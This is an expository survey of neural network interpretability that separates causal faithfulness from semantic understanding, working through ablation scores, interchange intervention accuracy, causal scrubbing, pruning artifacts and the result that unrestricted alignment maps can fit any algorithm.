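# Tests that tell causal faithfulness apart from understanding in neural network interpretability

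## What faithfulness and understanding mean, and what a test of the difference must do

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples, so nobody writes down the steps the network uses to do its task. Interpretability researchers try to recover those steps and state them in a form people can follow.

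An explanation of a neural network can fail in two separate ways. It can get the network's causal structure wrong by singling out parts that don't produce the behavior being explained. It can also get the causal structure right but leave the reader with no idea what the parts represent. *Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which the causal structure in an explanation matches the one the network uses. *Semantic understanding* is knowing what the parts represent or do, in terms the reader already knows, well enough to answer new questions about the network.

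Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can compute every internal value exactly, and can change any of them at will. Researchers still do not understand the networks, so poor access is not the obstacle.

### Terms

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence, by computing many intermediate numbers. An *activation* is one of these numbers, or a list (vector) of them. A *component* is any part of the network that an explanation refers to, such as a neuron, which computes one number from many others, or an attention head, which moves information between word positions in a language model.

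A component can also be a *feature*. If part of a network computes a thousand numbers at once, researchers can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that they treat as one unit of meaning, such as a mix of the thousand numbers that is high whenever the text is in French. Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that anyone who uses one has already assumed that features lie along straight directions and that few are active at a time.

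A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that, according to an explanation, produces a given behavior. A *label* is the explanation's wording for what a component represents or does, such as "French text".

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation or a weight to see what follows. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, perhaps by setting it to zero or to its average. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. Interventions help separate causes from correlates. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes an account on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probabilities of E's values, by a route that runs only through C.

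### Same outputs, same steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two meanings of "faithful explanation". An explanation is *behaviorally* faithful if it and the network produce the same outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's as well. Formally, an explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a network M over a range of input data D to the extent that the activations sᵢ that E gives for each layer i closely match the activations xᵢ that M computes there.

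A printed table of all 10,000 sums from 00 + 00 to 99 + 99 is behaviorally faithful, with no errors, to a machine that adds two-digit numbers. But the table has no intermediate steps, so it doesn't show how the machine adds.

Matching activations is slightly weaker than matching causes. Suppose two components hold the same value on every input in D, but only one affects the output. An explanation built on the one that doesn't would still match the activations perfectly. Researchers could catch the mistake by changing that component and seeing that the output stays the same, which is why tests of causal faithfulness rely on interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to want this too, since they elsewhere describe the goal as matching the network's causal structure at every stage. Researchers have several ways of turning "closely match" into a score, but the definition compares only numbers,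 so the wording of the labels doesn't affect the result.

### A chip with every wire known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on an object that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it.

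In their lesion experiment, they forced each transistor in turn to stay "on" and checked whether the processor still drew each game's first frame. For 1,560 transistors, the lesion stopped all three games. For 200 it stopped two, and for 186 only one. They list 1,565 transistors whose lesion made no difference.

The transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, and none is specialized for any game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, however, the 186 transistors seem specialized for particular games, and one might speak of a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" and say that a result from one set of games would probably not carry over to others.

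Correlations were no more useful. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. Jonas and Kording show five of these, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the brightness of the pixel about to be drawn. Someone who labelled them "pixel brightness" would have been wrong despite the strong correlation.

The lesion data are limited to one yes-or-no outcome per game, and the simulation covered only the games' start-up. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. The simulator is a stronger example. It reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is about as faithful as a causal model can be, and anyone can run it to find out what a given lesion does. Even so, the wiring still has to be interpreted.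 An algorithm that searched the part of the chip containing three of its registers (small internal stores) for transistor types and repeated patterns found some structure, but Jonas and Kording judge that the results come nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording know what such an account looks like because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units that carry it out. One of those units does arithmetic and contains a small circuit that adds two binary digits and outputs a result and a carry. This description includes hardly any individual transistors.

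### Making understanding testable

Asking people whether they understand something is a poor way to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts the philosopher Carl Hempel's warning that an explanation can resolve a person's puzzlement and still be scientifically inadequate. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A reader who says that an explanation of a network "makes sense" may be making the same mistake.

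Woodward (1997) offered a criterion that is easier to check. In his view, a good explanation lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions about what it explains. The standard example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Coulomb's law, applied to the shape of the wire and the charge along it, gives the field's strength at any distance. The same method also gives the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. The wire's color is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

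The chip simulator easily meets Woodward's criterion on its own. A person who can run the simulator can answer any question about altered transistors, but may still understand nothing. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) offers a second criterion, that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can see its qualitative consequences without working through the exact calculation. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on context and can change over time. For neural networks, the two criteria together suggest a test in which a *predictor*, which can be a person or a model, receives the explanation and must forecast what the network will do without running it.

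Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes how someone can have a correct explanation without fully understanding it. A biology student memorizes the formulas for "effective population", an adjusted population size that corrects for facts such as animals mating mostly with their neighbors. The student picks the right formula and gets the right answer, but doesn't know why using the actual population size would be wrong. Strevens thinks the student does not grasp one of the properties in the explanation. On his account, a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognize instances of it. This applies fairly directly to labels, since a reader who grasps what a component represents should be able to tell which inputs will activate it.

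Philosophers disagree about how to define understanding. Some, including de Regt and Catherine Elgin, treat it as a set of abilities, like those of a mechanic who can make sense of an engine they have never seen. Others, such as Kareem Khalifa, hold that it is a form of knowledge and that the abilities involved are ordinary. Still others tie understanding to compression, which means restating many observations in a shorter form. Philosophers also dispute whether a person who arrives at a correct account by luck understands anything. These disagreements seem to matter little in practice, because both the ability view and the knowledge view predict that a person who understands will do well on new questions, though their supporters may disagree about whether doing well is enough.

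Understanding is relative to a reader, and tests cannot remove this complication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with. They also raise the possibility of "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no human could understand. They conjecture, without giving an argument, that few of these matter.

### An adder with three parts

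Suppose a small network has learned to add two-digit numbers the way schoolchildren do. A researcher finds three components inside it, A, B and C, and draws the causal graph. A and B each receive the ones digits of both numbers, and C receives the two tens digits. A sets the last digit of the output, while B and C together set the digits before it. She also tabulates each component's value for every combination of inputs.

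On the sum 27 + 58, A is 5, B is 1, C is 7, and the output is 85. If she copies B's value from this sum into a run of 21 + 34, the output becomes 65 instead of 55. She can predict this from her graph and tables, along with the result of every other intervention on the three components. Her explanation is therefore completely faithful, although it doesn't yet assign a meaning to any of the components.

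A reader given only this anonymous version can look up answers. B's table has 100 rows, one for each pair of ones digits, with the value 1 in 45 rows and 0 in the other 55. A patient reader would soon notice that the 1s occur exactly where the digits add up to ten or more, and would work out the missing label without help. Patience is enough for three components, but is unlikely to be enough for the 3,510 transistors in the 6502.

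Suppose the researcher now adds the correct labels, so that A is the last digit of the answer, B is the carry, and C is the sum of the tens digits. The reader no longer needs the tables. If asked what happens when B is forced to 0, they can say that the answer to 27 + 58 will be ten too low, that 21 + 34 will be unaffected because it has no carry, and that no answer will be too high. They have answered the kind of question Woodward describes, in the way de Regt and Dieks had in mind.

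Finally, suppose she swaps the labels of A and B by mistake and changes nothing else. The mistake is easy to miss because the two components receive the same inputs.

| Intervention on 27 + 58 | Forecast from correct labels | Forecast from swapped labels | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force A to 0 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Force B to 0 | 75 | 80 | 75 |

A reader who trusts the swapped labels gets both forecasts wrong, even though the graph, the tables and the match with the network have not changed.

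### The relabelling argument

The adder is a case of something general. An explanation has a causal part G, made up of the nodes, the arrows, the tables and the record of which network component each node stands for. It also has a set of labels L. A standard faithfulness score compares the values that G predicts with the values that the network M computes, with or without interventions, so it depends on M and G alone. Exchanging two labels turns L into a different set L′ and leaves G untouched. It follows that

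score(M, G, L) = score(M, G, L′).

L and L′ get the same score even if L is right and L′ is wrong, so the score cannot measure whether labels are right. More interventions or a more precise comparison would not help, because the score is calculated without using the labels.

This argument applies only to tests that calculate the score without using the labels. A researcher could instead make a label part of the calculation. "Carry" names a rule, so she could work out B's expected values from the word and compare them with the network's. Swapping the labels would then lower the score.

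Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria for representation, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, depend on the label in this way. Activations represent a named property under these criteria if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. The adder shows why the third criterion is needed. Across all pairs of ones digits, B carries some information about the last digit of the answer: when that digit is 0 there is a carry in nine cases out of ten, and when it is 9 there is never a carry. The network also uses B, since removing it makes many sums wrong. Someone testing the wrong label could therefore find some support for it from the first two criteria. An intervention would show that the label fails the third, because no change to B ever alters the last digit of the output.

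A useful test has to give wrong labels a lower score because they lead to worse predictions. It is not enough for the score to change when labels are swapped, since a score that rewarded familiar words would change too. Some swaps also do little harm. For example, confusing the ones digit of the first number with that of the second does not affect the sum. The test also has to withhold the tables from the predictor, who could otherwise answer correctly while ignoring the labels, and use cases that the label writer had not already seen.

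Faithfulness and understanding can then combine in four ways:

- Faithful and understood: the adder's graph with the correct labels.
- Faithful and not understood: the same graph with no labels or swapped ones, or the 6502 simulator.
- Understood and not faithful: the claim that the adder starts at 27 and counts up 58 times, which is easy to follow and gives the right sums.
- Neither: a transistor labelled "pixel brightness" because its switching happens to track the screen.

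## How the standard causal faithfulness scores are computed

Researchers score causal faithfulness in three main ways. They remove parts of the network and check whether the behavior persists, swap internal states between two inputs, or make every swap that an explanation implies is harmless. Geiger (2025) brings methods of all three kinds into one mathematical framework, causal abstraction, which treats an explanation as a simpler causal model. The explanation is faithful if it responds as the network does when both are changed in matching ways. The relabelling argument applies to all three procedures, but they differ in how much of the rest of the explanation they use.

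### Removing everything outside the circuit

If a circuit produces a behavior, the behavior should survive when the rest of the network contributes nothing. Researchers test this by ablating every component outside the circuit and running the network.

Computing the faithfulness scores also requires a measure m of the behavior. A language model gives each possible next word a number, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. After "The parents", a model that has the grammar right gives "are" a higher logit than "is". A common choice for m is the difference between the two logits, averaged over many such sentences.

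Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this measure to define two scores:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the intact network, m(∅) with every component ablated, m(C) with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(C̄) with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good despite the name.

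Suppose the intact network has an average logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything lowers it to 0.5. The circuit alone gives 3.65, and the network without the circuit gives 0.85. Faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1.

Completeness reveals omissions that faithfulness does not. Suppose two attention heads each detect whether the subject is plural, and either is enough alone. A circuit that includes only one of them can have a faithfulness near 1. Its completeness will also be near 1, because the other head still produces the behavior when the circuit is removed.

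Arora and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They used 300 pairs of sentences per task to rank neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference, and kept the highest-ranked ones. On 40 held-out pairs per task, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect scores on both measures, and finding and scoring these circuits did not require knowing what any neuron represents.

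That is an example of the relabelling argument, but ablation scores don't depend on other parts of the explanation either. The calculation needs only a list of the components to keep (or of the connections, if researchers ablate those). In the three-part adder, the list "A, B, C" has a faithfulness of 1 even if the researcher's table for B is full of errors, because the network computes B's values itself and the calculation doesn't use the table.

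### How the kind of ablation changes the score

Researchers ablate an activation by replacing it with zero, with its average over some dataset (*mean ablation*), or with its value on a different input (*resample ablation*). They can ablate whole components or single connections, at every word or only at some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of these choices.

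They then varied these choices for the best-known circuit in a language model, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference between the two names. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every word instead of only where the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, with single connections at specific words, had a median score well above 100%.

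A faithfulness score can exceed 100% because some components push the network's output away from the right answer. If these components lie outside the circuit, ablating them makes the circuit score higher than the whole network.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the intact network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each prompt first, the results are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found large differences of this kind in the real data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the network fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

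Some of these choices have a right answer. A circuit that specifies connections, for example, should be tested by ablating connections. For other choices, Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling does no harm because it replaces that information with an identical copy, while zero ablation destroys it. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

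The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a year later, deals with this partly by convention. It pairs each input with a fixed alternative input that supplies the replacement activations, so that everyone runs the same ablation. It also stops judging methods by a single circuit. A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and two metrics summarize the resulting curve. If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections, then

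CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the network, so 0 is best. Earlier work had used "faithfulness" for both goals. If faithfulness were 1.3 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.7 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.3.

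Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. On the task with two names, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.01 and 0.03, and on a set of hard science questions the best score was 0.18. These large differences give some confidence that the better methods find parts of the network that matter. As Mueller and colleagues expected, the best methods searched with the same kind of ablation that the benchmark uses for scoring. Both metrics still depend only on which connections the circuit keeps.

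### Swapping internal states between inputs

An *interchange intervention* tests more of the explanation, because the researcher has to propose an algorithm and say which activations correspond to each of its variables. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with a carry variable in two-digit addition. The main input is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the second input is 30 + 47, which doesn't.

1. Run the proposed algorithm on 17 + 25, but set the carry to 0, its value for 30 + 47. The algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42.
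2. Run the network on 17 + 25, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47.
3. Count a success if the network also outputs 32.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of successes over a set D of input pairs (b, c):

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ [ H(b, with X from c) = N(b, with Π from c) ]

H is the algorithm, N is the network, X is the variable, and Π is the set of activations aligned with it. The square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

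The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. In about half of all random pairs, the two sums have the same carry, so under the algorithm, the swap should not change the answer. An activation unrelated to addition would pass all of those tests. Mueller and colleagues therefore chose half of their pairs so that the swap must change the answer.

Accuracy for the carry was poor. It reached at most 65% at any layer in Llama 3.1 8B and was no better than chance in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that the methods cannot find. The same tests gave much better results on simple multiple-choice questions, where a variable for the position of the correct answer reached 91% in Llama. The low scores for the carry are evidence against an algorithm that most people would find natural.

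High scores need more careful interpretation. Distributed alignment search, the method that generally did best, uses training to find the directions in activation space that give the highest interchange accuracy. This training adjusts the *alignment map*, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. If that function is unrestricted, almost any algorithm can be made to fit.

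Neither an ablation score nor interchange accuracy depends on the variable's name, but interchange accuracy does depend on the algorithm's tables. If the researcher's rule for the carry is wrong, the algorithm will predict the wrong outputs and interchange accuracy will fall.

The researcher could even reverse the code, so that 1 means "no carry" and 0 means "carry". In general, she can replace the variable X with g(X), where g maps each value to a different new value, and change the next step of the algorithm from f(X) to f(g⁻¹(X)). The two changes cancel, so the new algorithm gives the same output as the original after every swap. She can therefore use the score only to support her claim about which inputs share a value and how that value affects later steps, not to determine what the values 0 and 1 stand for.

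#### Stronger swaps and error bars

Most papers report a faithfulness score as a single number from a few thousand tests. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds confidence intervals and requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions the score covers. If they fix the number of tests n in advance and each test gives a score between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

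√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is ±0.030.

This guarantee fails if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when they like them. Asiaee's remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that hold for every sample size at once. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 tests to ±0.070. A version that exploits low variation in the scores reduced it to about ±0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 Small.

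The method also shows how much a score depends on the intervention. Asiaee took a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and cut one layer from 512 units to 256. The test replaces some of the remaining units' activations with their values on another image, in both the original and the reduced network, and checks whether both networks predict the same digit. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the reduced networks could be certified at 0.90. The networks were the same in both tests, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the swap probability.

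A precise score can also fail to separate quite different explanations. On the task with two names, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads by restoring their normal activations in a run on an altered prompt. All recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the normal behavior. The calculation caps scores at 100%, so it would not show the kind of overshooting that Miller and colleagues had found. Asiaee states that the intervals cover only sampling error and do not show that the chosen metric captures the mechanism.

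### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter procedure. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of simple computations and matches each computation to a component of the network. If the explanation is correct, many activations are interchangeable, and the procedure swaps all of them at once.

In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and another component, C, supposedly don't matter. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, A's activations on these two inputs should be interchangeable.

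The full procedure starts from the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each component that feeds into the current one and that the explanation calls important, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on the claimed feature. Compute the component's activation from that input, applying these same steps to whatever feeds into it.
3. For components that the explanation calls unimportant, use their activations on a random input.
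4. Compute the output from this patchwork, and repeat with many reference inputs.

If the explanation is correct, the patchwork should perform about as well as the network. Redwood measures performance by the *loss*, a penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer. On its scale 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is the loss when the right answers are randomly shuffled:

recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network)

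Redwood applied this to a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, by checking that the string has equal numbers of each kind of parenthesis, that it starts with an opening parenthesis, and that its nesting depth never goes negative. Two further claims covered how these heads get their information. The first claim recovered 88% of the performance when combined with one of these and 84% when combined with the other, and all three together recovered 72%. Redwood also tested the usual account of *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The simple version of this account recovered only 35%, and a version with several extra pathways recovered 86%.

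The percentages are hard to interpret. A more detailed explanation allows more swaps and so tends to score lower, while one that treats the exact value of every activation as important allows almost no swaps and would score close to 100%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote a few months later that he was confused about what the numbers mean. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. Redwood stopped working on interpretability soon afterwards, partly because of these results.

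Causal scrubbing comes closer than the other two procedures to testing labels, because the researcher must turn each claimed feature into a rule that sorts inputs. Suppose she swaps both the names and the rules for A and B in the three-part adder. The procedure would then replace A's activation with one from a sum that has the same carry but often a different last digit, and the answers would come out wrong.

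The test can't check the wording of a feature's label because, according to Redwood, it covers only how the feature groups inputs. "Greater than 3" and "not greater than 3" put the inputs into the same two groups, so a label can be the opposite of the correct one without affecting the score, provided the later steps are adjusted to match. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset. If every French text in the data is a recipe and every recipe is in French, "French" and "recipe" will get the same score.

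### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, to make their circuits easier to read. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

They then used *pruning* to find a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. An optimizer switches nodes (single neurons or channels) on and off, fixes the switched-off ones at their average value, and looks for the smallest set that still does the task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. The circuit that determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another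 distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient for the tasks and that removing them badly damaged performance. They had better evidence for one circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full, unpruned network made those mistakes.

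A researcher replicated the work in early 2026 with models trained on simple stories. The main findings mostly held up. Weight-sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, and these circuits looked interpretable. But the replication produced strong evidence that pruning can construct a circuit that the network doesn't use.

The clearest case is a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Mia laughed," and has to continue with "she" or "he". The researcher changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, which a normally trained model would not have learned to give. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few, and someone who saw only the circuit's size and accuracy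 would have no reason to doubt it.

The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the original network, the attention head that matters for pronouns attends mainly to the name. In the pruned network, it attends equally to every word and gets the right answer only because the remaining nodes respond to names and almost nothing else. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One was negative for female names after pruning but positive for male names in the original. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned network. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for the original network, and the circuit's score would not reflect the error.

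The researcher also tested the circuits on new kinds of input. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. These strategies give different answers when both people have the same gender. The original network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second strategy. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached a low enough loss to count, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

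One cause may be a step near the end of the network that rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning leaves the activations smaller, so this step magnifies them more, and a few nodes can have an effect that originally required many. Fixing the rescaling at its original level made the circuits larger. These larger circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the bigger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the rescaling is at most part of the explanation.

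The replication does not directly test Gao and colleagues' circuits, because it mostly used zero ablation and they used mean ablation. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, while mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. In hindsight, the researcher thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Those standards require that any two values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable, and that nodes outside the circuit can take any value they normally have. The circuits met the first requirement only for some tasks, and early results suggested that the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. Gao and colleagues defended mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they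 help. This is probably true of ablations chosen at random, but pruning searches for the ones that help.

One proposed fix changes how that search removes nodes. When pruning always removes everything outside the circuit together, it can remove nodes whose large effects happen to cancel out. Researchers could instead remove random subsets of those nodes, or let an adversary pick the subset that does the most damage. A circuit that depends on an exact cancellation should then fail. The adversary has to use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and break faithful circuits too. The idea comes from researchers who use such ablations in a different method, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, and it may not work as well for pruning.

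## Why a perfect causal match can carry no understanding

Interchange accuracy depends on the alignment map, which researchers usually train to make the swaps work as well as possible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. Interchange accuracy can then be 100% regardless of how the network works, so the score is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

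### How the map can do the algorithm's work

An alignment map converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher assigns some of these numbers to the algorithm's variables, swaps them between two inputs, and uses the map's inverse to turn the result back into activations. A simple map only rotates the activation space, while an unrestricted one can rearrange activations in any way, as long as no two end up in the same place.

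Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and one of its layers keeps enough information to identify the input. A researcher wants to show that this layer contains a carry. She maps the layer's state to a list that repeats a unique code for the input in every position, so 17 + 25 becomes (1725, 1725) and 30 + 47 becomes (3047, 3047). She then assigns the first position to the carry, since the code determines the carry.

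Swapping the first position from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives (3047, 1725). No real input has two different codes in its list, so she can choose which activation the inverse returns. With the carry set to 0, her algorithm gives 32, so she picks an activation that makes the rest of the network output 32. If she does this for every mismatched list, every swap will succeed.

A colleague has a less plausible theory, that the network stores whether the first number is odd, rounds that number down to an even one, adds the second number, and then adds 1 if the stored value is "odd". This also gives correct sums. Since 30 is even, his algorithm's answer for the same swap is 16 + 25 = 41. He uses the same codes but picks an activation that makes the network output 41. Both researchers now have perfect interchange accuracy on the same network, but neither has learned how it adds.

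The general proof follows this plan one layer at a time. It relies on there being more real numbers than possible inputs, even if the list of inputs never ends. Each activation in every position can therefore have its own code, and every mismatched list can have a previously unused activation.

### How restrictive the assumptions are

The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Countable inputs.* The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
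- *Input-injectivity.* No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- *Output-surjectivity.* At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer. It need not be an activation that any real input produces.
- *Enough room.* The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
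- *Competence.* The network solves the task.

Input-injectivity is probably the most demanding of these. The three-part adder violates it, because 27 + 58 and 28 + 57 both give A = 5, B = 1 and C = 7. The first sum starts with an odd number and the second with an even one, so no map could recover the colleague's variable from A, B and C, and his theory would fail. Some algorithms can therefore be ruled out when a network discards information.

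Real networks may discard very little information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that before training, when its weights are random, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) is injective with probability 1, meaning that different inputs produce different activations. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

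The proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, which computers can generally only approximate. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, too few to give every possible prompt its own code. That is still more than enough for a test set of a few thousand or a few million inputs, so limited precision is unlikely to prevent a perfect score in practice.

A bigger gap is that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. It does not show that anyone could find the map by training on a limited number of examples, or that a trained map would work on new examples.

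### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigns single neurons to variables. A linear map rotates the activation space first. A nonlinear map is a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding or widening layers.

The first task was *hierarchical equality*. A small network receives four vectors and must output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The natural algorithm works out the two equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for this algorithm dropped substantially in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network stores the two equalities. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most powerful maps reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing, even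 on randomly initialized networks that could not do the task.

The second task was *indirect object identification*, the two-name task from the GPT-2 Small circuit. Sutter and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was 100% in randomly initialized models of all four sizes, although only the two larger models learn the task when trained.

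The theorem does not cover these results, because an untrained network does not meet its competence assumption. The results probably occur because every scored test includes a swap, so the map can steer the output each time.

Simpler maps worked better as training went on. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to read. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

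One algorithm for the hierarchical equality task, which stores a copy of the first vector, scored around 50% with every map. A nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with the full 1,280,000 it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The network seemed to contain the information, so the map was probably too small to use it. A low score can therefore also result from the map's limitations.

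### Restricting the map, and adding controls

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues have some of the best evidence that this restriction helps. They trained networks to use a particular one of two algorithms that always give the same answer, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)". Linear maps scored close to 100% for the algorithm that the network used, but only about 75% for the other algorithm in one version of the experiment and about 65% in the second version. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both versions.

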